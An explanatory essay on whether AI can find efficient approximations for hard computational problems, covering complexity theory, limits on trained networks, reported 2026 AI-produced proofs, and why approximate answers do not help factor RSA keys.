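# Can AI find cheap approximations for hard computational problems?

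## What makes a problem hard, and what an approximation could mean

Computational complexity theory is the study of how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with the size of its input. Since the early 1970s, researchers have catalogued thousands of problems for which nobody knows a fast algorithm. A few come from pure mathematics, but many more come from ordinary work, such as planning delivery routes, drawing up timetables or packing containers. Others underlie encryption, which is safe only while breaking it takes too long to be practical.

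Many people who think about advanced AI give these results little weight because, though exact solutions may be out of reach, they are seldom needed in practice. The strong form of this view is that every hard problem has an approximation that is fast to compute and good enough for practice, and that a sufficiently capable AI would find it. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes a milder version in *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. He thinks that AI and other advances have brought us to "Optiland", where we get most of the benefits of fast exact algorithms while encryption stays unbroken. Breaking encryption is also a hard problem, so Optiland contains an exception to the strong claim.

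AI can find an approximation that takes little compute only if one exists. Whether one exists for a given problem is a mathematical fact, but even when it does, a search can miss it or take a long time to find it. For example, researchers had known since the mid-1970s that a short certificate can establish that a number is prime, but three computer scientists at the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur found a fast test with an unconditional proof only in 2002, according to MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021). A capable AI might shorten delays like this.

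### Growth, P and NP

A traveler has a suitcase with a weight limit and 100 items, each with a weight and a value, and wants to pack the most valuable selection that stays within the limit. Computer scientists call this the knapsack problem, and a specific list of items with a specific limit is an instance of it.

The obvious method is to try every selection. Each item is either in or out, so 100 items allow 2¹⁰⁰ selections, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Trying them all at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years. An algorithm that needed only n² steps for n items would finish in 10,000 steps, which takes ten microseconds at the same speed. A computer a thousand times faster would barely help exhaustive search, raising the number of items it could handle in the same time from 100 to 110. With the n² algorithm, the number would rise to about 3,200.

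Running times such as n² or n³, where the power stays fixed as n grows, are polynomial. Running times such as 2ⁿ, where n is in the exponent, are exponential. Theorists treat polynomial algorithms as efficient and exponential ones as inefficient. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, points out that an algorithm with 1.00000001ⁿ steps would in practice beat one with n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, and that some growth rates fall between the two kinds. He defends the distinction because it hardly depends on the details of the machine, and because polynomial algorithms that call other polynomial algorithms remain polynomial. He also argues from experience that polynomial algorithms have mostly turned out to be usable and exponential ones mostly not.

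P is the class of problems that some polynomial-time algorithm solves. NP is the class of problems whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time, however hard they may be to find. The question "Is there a selection worth at least 5,000 dollars that weighs no more than 20 kilograms?" belongs to NP, because anyone given such a selection can check it by adding up the values and weights. Everything in P is also in NP. The P versus NP problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar prize, is whether the two classes are the same.

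A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Theorists prove this by showing how to quickly translate any instance of any NP problem into an instance of the problem at hand. The prototype is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to variables satisfies every clause in a logical formula, where each clause joins three variables or their negations with OR. Knapsack is also NP-hard. A fast exact algorithm for either would therefore give fast algorithms for all of NP, including the problems behind most encryption. Being in NP does not by itself make a problem NP-hard. For example, factoring large numbers is in NP, but nobody has shown that it is NP-hard.

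Finding an approximation is itself a search of this type. Aaronson recounts a 1956 letter in which the logician Kurt Gödel asked John von Neumann how fast a machine could decide whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. Trying every string takes about 2ⁿ steps, which is infeasible at n = 1,000. Checking a proof is easy, so if P = NP and the exponent in the running time is small enough, a machine could find any proof of reasonable length, including a proof that a new algorithm works. If P ≠ NP, no AI can quickly find every short proof that exists, but it might still find the particular proofs a researcher wants.

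### Ways around hardness

If P ≠ NP, an NP-hard problem has no algorithm that is fast, exact and correct on every instance of every size. NP-hardness alone doesn't rule out an algorithm that drops one of these requirements, and the suitcase example shows how much dropping one can help.

Special structure can make an instance easy to solve. Suppose every weight is a whole number of grams and the limit is 20 kilograms. A program can fill in a table with a row for each item and a column for each weight up to 20,000 grams. The entry in row i and column w is the greatest value obtainable from the first i items within weight w. To compute it, the program compares two options and keeps the larger value. It can leave item i out and copy the entry above, or include item i and add its value to the best result from the earlier items within the remaining weight. With 100 items, the table has 2 million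 entries, and a laptop can fill it in a moment. This is consistent with knapsack being NP-hard, because weights can have hundreds of digits, and the table would then need more columns than any computer can store.

With a little rounding, a similar table works for those instances too, though the solution may be slightly worse. Let V be the value of the most valuable single item that fits, and round every value down to a multiple of V/10,000. A selection contains at most 100 items and each loses less than V/10,000, so rounding lowers the total by less than V/100. Since the best packing is worth at least V, the packing found with the rounded values is guaranteed to reach 99 per cent of the best possible value. In units of V/10,000, each item's value is a whole number no greater than 10,000, so a table with columns for total value instead of weight has at most 100 million entries. For n items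 and a permitted fractional loss of ε, the table has about n³/ε entries, which is polynomial.

The approximation ratio is the value of the solution an algorithm guarantees, divided by the value of the best solution. (When the aim is to minimise something, such as the length of a route, the ratio is 1 or more.) For knapsack, polynomial-time algorithms can guarantee any ratio below 1, so the strong claim is true of it, and people found these algorithms in the 1970s. For some other problems, such as maximum cut, theorists have proved that reaching a certain ratio is itself NP-hard. For others, such as factoring, a ratio makes little sense, because a number close to a prime factor is generally not a factor itself.

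Many users don't need a guarantee. A heuristic, which is a method that often works but carries no guarantee, may do very well on typical instances. NP-hardness is a worst-case notion. If P ≠ NP, it implies that every fast algorithm fails on some instances, but it doesn't imply that such instances are common. Average-case hardness, meaning hardness on typical instances from a stated distribution, has to be argued separately. How hard typical instances are depends on the distribution. Nobody fills a suitcase with items chosen to make packing hard, but designers of encryption choose the random process that generates keys so that typical instances will be hard. A method that works only on the easy instances is little use to an attacker.

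Another option is to keep instances small. With 25 items there are about 34 million selections, and exhaustive search finishes in a fraction of a second. Better search methods and faster machines make larger instances practical, but the limit rises slowly if the algorithm takes exponential time.

One can also change the problem. If the cargo is flour and rice, a packer can take part of an item, so loading in order of value per gram until the weight limit is reached is optimal. A traveller with too many clothes can pay for a second suitcase. People may respond to hard problems this way most often, but it is easy to overlook because the original problem no longer seems to matter afterwards.

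People casually use the word "approximation" for five different things: accepting a slightly worse solution, solving only typical instances, relying on special structure, solving only small instances, and answering a different question. Evidence that a system can do one of these is poor evidence that it can do another. If a system packs a million real suitcases almost perfectly, we still don't know its approximation ratio on instances that an opponent picks.

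### A trained network as a circuit

AI can be used in two ways. An AI system may discover an ordinary algorithm, which then runs without the AI. Or a neural network trained on many instances of a problem may act as the solver, either outputting solutions or guiding a search. The second approach has a limit that does not depend on how the network is trained.

A neural network combines its input with a long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed. The trained network carries out the same sequence of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear steps on every input of a given size. Because a computer stores each number with limited precision, an engineer could in principle build the whole calculation out of AND, OR and NOT gates, as a Boolean circuit with no loops.

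A language model that writes out its reasoning still fits this description. Each word takes another pass through the same weights, and polynomially many passes through a polynomial-size network still make a polynomial-size circuit. Random choices do not change this, because Leonard Adleman proved in 1978 that, for each input size, one can fix in advance a polynomial number of random bits that work for every input of that size. A system that retrains itself on each new instance does not fit the description, but the retraining counts as running time.

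Training can be seen as precomputation. It may take years, and it may use examples that a slow exact solver worked out beforehand. Complexity theorists have long studied a more permissive model, which allows any circuit of polynomial size for each input size, no matter how hard that circuit is to find. A limit in this model therefore holds for every training method, including ones that nobody has thought of. The restriction to polynomial size is essential, because a circuit of exponential size could store the answer to every instance.

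Richard Karp and Richard Lipton's 1980 theorem, as improved by Michael Sipser, shows that if polynomial-size circuits could solve an NP-hard problem exactly, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. The hierarchy is a sequence of problem classes that starts with NP, where the question is whether a solution exists. Each higher level adds one more alternating "there is" or "for every", as in "is there a move such that, for every reply, there is a further move that wins?" A collapse would mean that any question with a fixed number of these alternating phrases could be rewritten with only two, which most theorists find nearly as hard to believe as P = NP.

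The proof starts with a question of the form "for every x, is there a y that passes a given quick check?" Suppose small circuits for NP-hard problems exist. A circuit that decides whether a suitable y exists can also be used to find one, by fixing the bits of y one at a time and testing after each whether a solution remains. The question then becomes "is there a small circuit that, for every x, outputs a y that passes the check?" A faulty circuit can't cause a false yes, because its outputs must pass the check. This swaps the order of "for every" and "there is", and repeating the swap shortens longer chains of these phrases one step at a time.

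So no amount of training yields polynomial-size networks that solve every instance of an NP-hard problem, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. The theorem concerns exact solutions on all instances. It does not rule out networks that do well on typical instances, or that approximate solutions within a ratio nobody has proved NP-hard to achieve. Because it describes how network size grows with instance size, it also does not rule out a network of manageable size that solves every instance up to, say, 200 variables. Nor does it cover problems that may not be NP-hard, such as factoring. As far as anyone knows, small circuits for factoring could exist without the hierarchy collapsing.

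### Whether P versus NP is still open

Like most known limits on algorithms, the Karp–Lipton theorem is conditional. A proof that a problem is NP-hard rules out a fast exact algorithm only if P ≠ NP, and the same condition applies to a proof that a certain approximation ratio is NP-hard to achieve. The Karp–Lipton limit assumes that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse, which is a stronger assumption because the hierarchy might collapse even if P ≠ NP.

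Little has been proved unconditionally about how hard these problems are. Showing that no polynomial-size circuit solves an NP-hard problem requires proving that the number of gates needed eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that, for general circuits and comparable explicit problems, the known lower bounds were only linear until November 2026. That month, Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of MIT noticed a slightly better bound in a long OpenAI preprint on another subject. Under that bound, deciding whether a list contains a repeated element takes at least about n(log n)ᵃ gates, for some positive constant a. A separate preprint of 4 December states a bound of this kind on its own. Neither preprint has been peer reviewed, and the computer-checked part of OpenAI's work does not fully cover its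 bound. Even if the bound is correct, it is far weaker than the superpolynomial bound needed for an NP-hard problem.

Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces an unpublished note, written about two years earlier, that gives two reasons why theorists believe P ≠ NP. The first is that many people have tried and failed to find fast algorithms for NP-hard problems. The second is that a fast algorithm for one such problem would give fast algorithms for all of NP. The note's author finds the second reason more compelling, though it is not a proof.

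The first reason has lost some force since then. The exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced in 1999, is the conjecture that 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0, where n is the number of variables. Hundreds of papers depend on it. In late October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an AI-produced proof that it is false. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm takes about 2^(C·n·log log n/√log n) time for some constant C. For large enough n, that exponent is smaller than cn for any constant c > 0. OpenAI also released a computer-checked proof of a slightly weaker bound, written in the Lean language, but people must still confirm that its formal statement matches the paper.

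Fortnow had not verified the argument but thought it safe to treat the hypothesis as refuted. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simplified proofs within days, and by 28 November there was an even simpler refutation, reported in Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026). Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams are organising an independent review and have asked people not to treat their involvement as certification, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*.

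This is evidence for the discovery part of the strong claim, since AI systems found a kind of algorithm that many specialists had assumed did not exist. But the algorithm is far from fast. With C set to 1 and logarithms to base 2 (an arbitrary but illustrative choice), the bound is no better than 2ⁿ at 100 or 10,000 variables, and the exponent falls to half of n only at around 10⁷⁷ variables. Williams called it "still a theoretical result" in an AFP interview published in The Standard as *Shock, vindication, regret*, though he also thinks it opens the way to much more efficient computing. P versus NP remains open, because the running time is subexponential, not polynomial.

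A second announcement, closer in subject, came in November, when Anthropic published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an analogue of P ≠ NP for circuits that only add and multiply. The paper states that it does not resolve P versus NP, and Anthropic's documentation states that "No human mathematician has checked the proof", as NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports. The proof does have a Lean certificate. Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that circuits of this kind could be much weaker than ordinary ones, so a limit on them does not carry over to ordinary circuits.

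As of early December 2026, P versus NP is still open, and specialists disagree about how long it will remain so. Fortnow wrote in June that he did not expect a proof in his lifetime, from people or machines, because polynomial-time algorithms need not resemble a search at all. He gives a deliberately absurd example from Gasarch, an algorithm that tests whether a network contains a group of k mutually connected points by computing the network's eigenvalues, which are certain characteristic numbers, and checking whether two of them at prime positions differ by more than 1/k. This algorithm does not work, but a proof of P ≠ NP has to rule it out along with every other polynomial-time algorithm. A commenter under the post objected that Alan Turing's proof about the halting problem also rules out infinitely many algorithms, and is simple. The objection is fair up to a point, but Turing's method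 works by simulating algorithms and contradicting them, and theorists have shown that this method alone cannot settle P versus NP.

On 24 November, even after the proof that VP ≠ VNP, Fortnow still called P versus NP "far out of reach for man or machine". A day later, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". His reason was OpenAI's claim to have proved that multiplying two n × n matrices takes substantially more than n² steps, a result he had never expected to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. He also expects surprising new algorithms.

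It is hard to know how much weight to give either forecast. In June, Fortnow was also sceptical about formal proof, because he could not get an AI to produce a full Lean proof of even a trivial fact about P. Within five months, the laboratories were publishing Lean certificates for major results in the field. His technical point still stands, though, since none of the new results provides a method for handling general polynomial-time computation. If Aaronson is right, hardness results that now depend on P ≠ NP would become unconditional, including those for approximation ratios. The limit on trained networks would still depend on the stronger statement about circuits, and typical instances, special structure, small sizes and changed questions would be as open as before.

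## Integer factoring: why a nearly right answer does not help

Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not establish how hard it is to factor large numbers, and much of the world's encryption depends on that difficulty. Factoring a number means finding the primes that multiply to give it. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover them from their product.

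RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman introduced in 1977, bases encryption on this difference. The owner of a key picks two secret primes, p and q, and publishes their product N together with a second number e. To encrypt a message, written as a number x smaller than N, a sender raises x to the power e and keeps the remainder after division by N. Anyone who knows p and q can use (p − 1)(q − 1) to work out another exponent, d, that reverses the encryption. For example, if p = 83 and q = 97, then N = 8,051. With e = 5, the message 10 becomes 3,388, the remainder when 10⁵ is divided by 8,051. To recover 10, the owner raises 3,388 to the power d, which is 3,149, and again keeps the remainder after division by 8,051.

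In RSA-2048, a common version, N has 2,048 bits, or about 617 decimal digits, and each prime has about 1,024 bits. Factoring such a number with today's algorithms and machines would take longer than the age of the universe, according to Infobae's *Rumores de un avance clave de la Inteligencia Artificial en criptografía* (2026). Most numbers are much easier to begin factoring, since half are even and a third are divisible by 3. RSA avoids these easy cases by using only products of two random primes of similar length.

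### Closeness in value

The square root of 8,051 is about 89.7, so one of its two prime factors must be smaller than that and the other larger. The nearest whole number, 90, is within 9 per cent of both factors, 83 and 97. A driver whose route is 9 per cent longer than the best one still delivers every parcel, but 90 does not divide 8,051 and by itself reveals neither factor. The problem is worse for larger numbers. An estimate of a 1,024-bit prime factor that is off by one part in a million fixes only about the first 20 bits, which leaves around 2¹⁰⁰⁴ numbers to try.

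Yet 90 does lead to the factors of 8,051, by a method that Pierre de Fermat found in the seventeenth century. The method is to find a square that exceeds N by another square. Here the first attempt succeeds, since 90² − 8,051 = 49 = 7². So 8,051 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7) = 83 × 97.

Fermat's method works so quickly here because the two factors are close together. The number 8,077 is almost the same size, but its factors are 41 and 197, so the method has to try every number from 90 to 119. For two random 1,024-bit primes, it would typically need more than 10³⁰⁰ attempts. A key generator that picked neighbouring primes would produce keys that anyone could break immediately, however long they were.

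Knowing the approximate ratio of the factors also helps. In 1895, F. W. Lawrence extended Fermat's method to use this hint. Suppose we know that one factor of 8,077 is about five times the other. Multiplying by 5 gives 40,385, which is the product of 197 and 5 × 41 = 205. Because these are close together, Fermat's method succeeds on the first attempt, with 201² − 40,385 = 4². Researchers have trained neural networks to estimate the ratio, but *Semiprime Factorization with Discrete Diffusion and Beam Search* (O'Donoghue, Tomašev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the performance "has not been promising". A rough ratio is enough for 8,077 only because the number is small, and larger numbers require a far more precise estimate.

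### Half of a factor's bits

Coppersmith (1997) proved in *Small Solutions to Polynomial Equations, and Low Exponent RSA Vulnerabilities* that if N is the product of two primes P and Q, an estimate of P that is correct in its leading ¼ log₂ N bits is enough to factor N in polynomial time. When P and Q have similar lengths, that is half the bits of P. An earlier method by Rivest and Shamir needed about two thirds of them.

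The factor P equals P₀ + x, where P₀ is the known part and x is the unknown remainder. Dividing N by P₀ gives the leading part of Q, so Q = Q₀ + y, and therefore (P₀ + x)(Q₀ + y) = N. One equation in two unknowns is normally not enough to determine them, but here x and y are small compared with P and Q. Coppersmith's method multiplies the equation by various powers of x and y and arranges the coefficients as a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. A standard procedure for finding short vectors in lattices then produces a second equation that every sufficiently small solution must also satisfy. Ordinary algebra solves the two equations for x and y. The method works as long as the bounds on x and y multiply to no more than about √N, which is why half the bits of P must be known.

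In a small example, facthacks' *Lattice techniques* factors 314,159,265,358,979,323 using an estimate of 317,213,000 for one factor. The estimate is too low by 509, less than two parts in a million, and the method recovers the exact factor, 317,213,509. Fermat's method would have been slow here because the other factor is about three times as large.

The theorem exposed a weakness in one published scheme, which put a person's identity in the leading 264 bits of P, for a 1,024-bit N, to identify the key's owner. Coppersmith pointed out that knowing the leading 256 bits of P is enough to factor N.

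For RSA-2048, half of a factor's bits is 512, which gives an estimate correct to about one part in 10¹⁵⁴. A fast way to produce such estimates would also give a fast algorithm for factoring, so approximating to this accuracy is no easier than solving the problem exactly. A slightly worse estimate is still useful. Someone with 500 correct bits can try all 4,096 possibilities for the next 12 and run Coppersmith's method on each. But every missing bit doubles the work, so estimates go from amounting to a solution to being practically worthless within a narrow range. Someone with 20 correct bits would have to try 2⁴⁹² possibilities.

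### Partial information about a message

An attacker may only want to read messages, not find the factors. They might settle for reading some of the messages, or for learning a little about each one.

A program that could decrypt 1 per cent of all possible messages under an RSA key could be used to decrypt every message sent with that key. Given an encrypted message, the attacker picks a random number r, encrypts it and multiplies the two encrypted numbers. Because RSA raises numbers to a power, the result is an encryption of r times the message, which is equally likely to be almost any number below N. If the attacker tries a new r each time, the program will decrypt one of these disguised messages after about a hundred attempts on average, and the attacker can then divide by r. Typical messages under a given key are therefore as hard to read as the hardest ones. The argument does not apply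 across different keys, and some keys are easy to break, as Fermat's method shows.

The second option is to settle for partial information, such as the last bit of x, which shows whether x is even or odd. Suppose a program always gets this bit right. The attacker multiplies the encrypted message by an encryption of 2, which gives an encryption of the remainder when 2x is divided by N, and runs the program on the result. If x is less than N/2, the remainder is 2x, which is even. If x is greater than N/2, the remainder is 2x − N, which is odd because N is odd. The last bit therefore shows which half of the range x lies in. Repeating this with 4x, 8x and so on halves the range each time, so about 2,048 answers reveal the whole message under RSA-2048.

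In *RSA and Rabin Functions* (1988), Alexi, Chor and colleagues proved the much stronger result that a program that guesses the last bit only slightly better than chance is enough. Cryptographers call such a bit hard-core. The proof is difficult because an unreliable program may repeat its mistake whenever it is given the same question, so the attacker has to ask many different questions with related answers.

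Suppose the attacker wants the last bit of s, a small number that is the remainder when some multiple of the message is divided by N. They pick another such remainder, t, at random. Unless t + s exceeds N, s is even exactly when t and t + s have the same last bit. Michael Ben-Or, Benny Chor and Adi Shamir had earlier asked the program about both t and t + s, for many choices of t, and taken a majority vote. Since an error on either question could spoil the comparison, they needed a program that was right more than 75 per cent of the time. Alexi and colleagues found a way to ask only about t + s. The attacker picks two random remainders, y and z, and tries every combination of their last bits and approximate sizes, which is feasible because there are few combinations. With the correct combination, the attacker can work out the last bits of nearly all the numbers y + z, y + 2z, y + 3z and so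 on, and use these numbers as values of t. Once the attacker can reliably find the last bits of small remainders, a variant of Euclid's algorithm for greatest common divisors recovers the message.

The running time is polynomial but large. If the program is right 51 per cent of the time and N has 2,048 bits, the bound in the paper is roughly 10²⁶ operations, even ignoring constant factors. *Stronger Security Proofs for RSA and Rabin Bits* (Fischlin and Schnorr, 2000) later gave a simpler and tighter proof. The theorem matters mainly as evidence of security, because if inverting RSA is hard, no fast method can do even slightly better than chance on this bit. It does not cover every kind of partial information. For example, anyone can compute a quantity called the Jacobi symbol of the message from its encryption, though this rarely helps an attacker.

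Inverting RSA might also be easier than factoring. Someone who can factor N can read the messages, but nobody has proved the converse, and there could be another way to undo the exponent e. The converse has been proved for Michael Rabin's variant, which squares the message instead of raising it to the power e. Reading messages then requires taking square roots modulo N, which means finding numbers whose squares leave a given remainder after division by N.

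The example of 8,051 shows why this is equivalent to factoring. Both 7² and 90² leave the remainder 49, so 49 has two square roots that are not negatives of each other, and their difference, 83, is a factor. Suppose someone has a program that finds square roots modulo N. They pick a random number, square it and give the program only the result. The square is the same whichever root they started with, so about half the time the program returns a root that is neither the original nor its negative. The difference between the two roots then shares a prime factor with N, which Euclid's algorithm finds quickly. For a slightly modified version of Rabin's system in which both primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, Alexi and colleagues proved that guessing the last bit slightly better than chance is also enough to factor N.

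### Learning to decrypt from examples

One could try to find such a guess with machine learning, because training data is easy to generate. Anyone with a public key can encrypt millions of random messages, pair each encrypted message with the last bit of the original, and train a network on these pairs to predict the bit for new messages.

Kearns and Valiant, in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, turned this idea into a limit on learning. For any given key, a fairly simple function computes the last bit. Its input includes the encrypted message c and its repeated squares c², c⁴, c⁸ and so on, modulo N, which anyone can compute. Someone who knows d can decrypt the message by multiplying together the powers whose exponents add up to d. In the earlier example, d = 3,149 = 2,048 + 1,024 + 64 + 8 + 4 + 1, so six powers are enough. A Boolean formula of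 polynomial size can do this multiplication and output the last bit.

If an algorithm could learn any such formula from random examples in polynomial time, it could learn this one from the attacker's own examples and predict the last bit of new messages. By the hard-core bit theorem, the attacker could then read the messages in full. So if RSA is secure, no such learning algorithm exists. This holds whether the algorithm outputs a formula, a neural network or anything else, because the attacker only needs its predictions.

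In *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, Angluin and Kharitonov extended this kind of result to learners that can choose inputs and ask for the correct outputs. Their result covers threshold circuits with a fixed number of layers, which are essentially small neural networks whose units output only 0 or 1. It holds if inverting RSA is hard, or if factoring is hard for the kind of numbers used in Rabin's modified system.

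A small network that decrypts messages under a given key exists, because the key's owner could build one from d. But these theorems show that, if the encryption is secure, there is no efficient way to find such a network from examples. The strong claim about approximations tends to confuse the existence of a small network with the ability to find it. The theorems do not imply that networks will struggle with images or language, which nobody designed to hide a key.

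### Networks trained to factor

Training a network to factor numbers in general is more ambitious, since the network has to work for every key. In November 2026, O'Donoghue and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the most detailed experiments so far. They gave a network the bits of N and trained it to fill in hidden bits of the two factors. To factor a new number, the network starts with all the factor bits hidden and guesses them, then repeatedly hides some and revises its guesses over thousands of steps. The table shows how often a single run found the exact factors of numbers not used in training.

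| Maximum length of N | Network parameters | Success with 1,024 steps | Success with 16,384 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 bits | 325 million | 64.6% | 87.6% |
| 40 bits | 325 million | 1.9% | 8.3% |
| 68 bits | 12 billion | 0% | 0% |

Even the best of these results is poor compared with elementary methods. At 30 bits, dividing by every odd number up to 2¹⁵ always finds a factor within 16,384 divisions, whereas the network made 16,384 passes through 325 million parameters and still failed one time in eight. It did this poorly despite a very favorable training set. Only about 6 million products of two primes exist at this size, and training covered all but the test numbers about 266 times over. The network had seen the prime factors of the test numbers many times in other products.

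This much training is impossible for larger numbers. In tests with factors of 15 to 18 bits, each additional bit roughly doubled the training needed to reach the same loss, a measure of prediction error. Trial division slows at the same rate, and O'Donoghue and colleagues describe the network as a kind of learned brute-force search. If the trend continued from 15-bit factors to the 1,024-bit factors of RSA-2048, training would have to increase more than 10³⁰³-fold. But people have factored an 896-bit number with a conventional algorithm, the number field sieve.

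The paper's abstract nevertheless reports "successfully factoring 68-bit integers", up from an earlier record of 56 bits for learned methods. This rests on one success in 15,523 attempts, in which the network got the first 19 of a factor's 34 bits right and Coppersmith's method supplied the rest. The researchers calculated that a program with no training, which picks one factor at random from the possible range and divides to get the other, would produce 0.62 such successes on average. A single success is therefore unremarkable, since that program would have at least one about 46 per cent of the time. The body of the paper attributes the result to chance.

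Partial scores were also misleading. In validation tests, networks for larger numbers predicted about 73 per cent of the factor bits correctly, but these tests left some of the bits visible. The researchers worked out that a program with no ability to factor could also score about 73 per cent by copying the visible bits, filling in a few more by simple arithmetic and guessing the rest.

*Searching for Primes* (2026) reports a smaller experiment that met the same obstacle in another form. It recasts factoring as a game in which each move replaces one counter with two in the next lower position, much like undoing a carry in binary multiplication. A network trained to imitate a solver's moves never assembled a complete solution, but it solved every instance once its input included the target position. It had learned how to make the moves but could not work out which position to aim for without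 being given the answer.

O'Donoghue and colleagues conclude that predicting factor bits directly poses "no present or future threat" to RSA. They extrapolate the claim about the future from small numbers and one family of networks, though Coppersmith's theorem and the hard-core bit results give no reason to expect the trend to ease for larger numbers. The conclusion also covers only learned solvers, and not an AI system that discovers a new factoring algorithm, since such a system would not have to predict bits.

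### How secure the hardness of factoring is

Such an algorithm is easier to imagine for factoring than for an NP-hard problem. Consider the question "Does N have a factor between 2 and k?" The prime factorisation of N is a short certificate for either answer, because anyone can check it quickly by multiplying the primes and testing that each is prime. For NP-hard problems, theorists know of no short certificates for "no" in general. If factoring were NP-hard, every problem in NP would have short certificates for "no", and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its first level. Most theorists therefore believe that factoring is not NP-hard.

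Theorists do not expect a fast algorithm for factoring to give fast algorithms for the rest of NP, which removes one of the main reasons for confidence that factoring is hard. The case for hardness rests largely on failed attempts to find a fast algorithm, though these have made considerable progress. For a number with n digits, Aaronson gives running times of roughly 2ⁿ for trying all divisors, 2^√n for the best algorithm with a proven running time, and 2^(n^(1/3)) for the number field sieve, whose analysis relies on unproved conjectures.

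The clearest sign that factoring has exploitable structure is an algorithm for quantum computers that Peter Shor published in 1994. It factors numbers in polynomial time by finding how many steps a certain sequence takes to repeat. To factor 8,051, for example, it can use the remainders left when powers of 2 are divided by 8,051. The remainders start 2, 4, 8, 16 and repeat every 1,968 steps, so 2¹⁹⁶⁸ leaves remainder 1. Half that exponent gives 2⁹⁸⁴, which leaves remainder 1,163, so 1,163² also leaves remainder 1. This means 8,051 divides 1,163² − 1 = 1,162 × 1,164. Since 8,051 divides neither number alone, each contains one of its prime factors. Euclid's algorithm finds the greatest common divisor of 8,051 and each number, which is 83 for 1,162 and 97 for 1,164.

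This is Fermat's difference of squares again, but the factors no longer need to be close together. An ordinary computer can do every step quickly except finding the length of the cycle, which for an RSA key is usually far too long to step through. A quantum computer can put a huge range of exponents into superposition and use interference to find the length. No existing quantum computer is large and reliable enough to do this for RSA-2048. Nobody knows a comparable method for NP-hard problems, which in general have no repeating pattern of this kind.

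It is not known whether an ordinary computer could find the cycle length quickly, or factor without it. In early December 2026 there were unconfirmed rumours that an AI laboratory had found a polynomial-time factoring algorithm. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) reports that the Anthropic paper of 30 November, which some people had expected to break RSA, was not about RSA. Even a polynomial-time algorithm might leave RSA usable for a while. IlSoftware.it gives the example of an algorithm that needs n¹⁰ operations for an n-bit number. A machine performing 10¹⁸ operations a second would take about 41 million years to run it on RSA-2048.

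## Integer factoring: what AI systems changed in 2026

In September 2026, two engineers set successive records for factoring RSA challenge numbers, both with help from AI systems. Both used an existing algorithm, the general number field sieve, which mathematicians developed around 1990. It is still the fastest published method on ordinary computers for factoring large numbers without special structure.

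### How the number field sieve works

Like Fermat's method, the sieve looks for two squares whose difference is a multiple of N. Fermat's method takes 30 attempts to factor 8,077, because it tries squares until one of them minus 8,077 is also a square. A quicker way is to combine several differences that are not squares, such as these.

| Square | Square minus 8,077 | Prime factors of the difference |
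|---|---|---|
| 83² | −1,188 | −(2² × 3³ × 11) |
| 89² | −156 | −(2² × 3 × 13) |
| 93² | 572 | 2² × 11 × 13 |

In the product of the three differences, every prime appears an even number of times and the minus signs cancel, so the product is a square, 10,296². Since 83 × 89 × 93 = 686,991, the squares 686,991² and 10,296² leave the same remainder when divided by 8,077. Their difference, (686,991 − 10,296) × (686,991 + 10,296), is therefore a multiple of 8,077. Applying Euclid's algorithm to the first bracket and 8,077 gives their common factor, 197.

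For large N, almost every difference has a large prime factor that no other difference shares, which makes it useless. Most of the work goes into finding the rare differences whose prime factors are all small. The program lists many candidates and, for each small prime, marks the candidates it divides. A candidate that factors completely into small primes gives a "relation". Once there are more relations than small primes, the product of some subset of them must be a square. Linear algebra finds that subset by tracking only whether each prime appears an odd or even number of times.

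Small candidates are more likely than large ones to have only small prime factors. The candidates in the method above are about half as long as N, and the number field sieve uses much shorter ones. It chooses a polynomial f with fairly small coefficients and a whole number m for which f(m) is a multiple of N. Each pair of small whole numbers a and b gives two candidates, a − bm and another number computed from f. The pair counts as a relation if both candidates have only small prime factors. The sieve then combines a suitable collection of relations into two squares, using the algebra of number fields, which extend the ordinary fractions by a root of a polynomial.

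### From 862 bits to 2,048

Allowing more small primes makes relations easier to find, but the program then needs more of them. The best compromise gives a running time that Lenstra and Pomerance (1992), in *A rigorous time bound for factoring integers*, write in this form:

L[a, b] = exp(b · (ln N)ᵃ · (ln ln N)¹⁻ᵃ)

If a = 1, L[a, b] reduces to Nᵇ, which is exponential in the number of digits. If a = 0, it reduces to (ln N)ᵇ, which is polynomial. The number field sieve takes about L[1/3, 1.923] steps, where 1.923 is the cube root of 64/9.

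The smaller of the two numbers factored in September, RSA-260, has 260 digits, or 862 bits. Its natural logarithm is about 597, and the logarithm of that is about 6.39, so the formula gives e^55.8, or about 1.7 × 10²⁴ steps. For a 2,048-bit key, the two logarithms are about 1,420 and 7.26, and the formula gives e^81.0, or about 1.5 × 10³⁵ steps. By this estimate, factoring the key takes about 9 × 10¹⁰ times as much work as factoring RSA-260.

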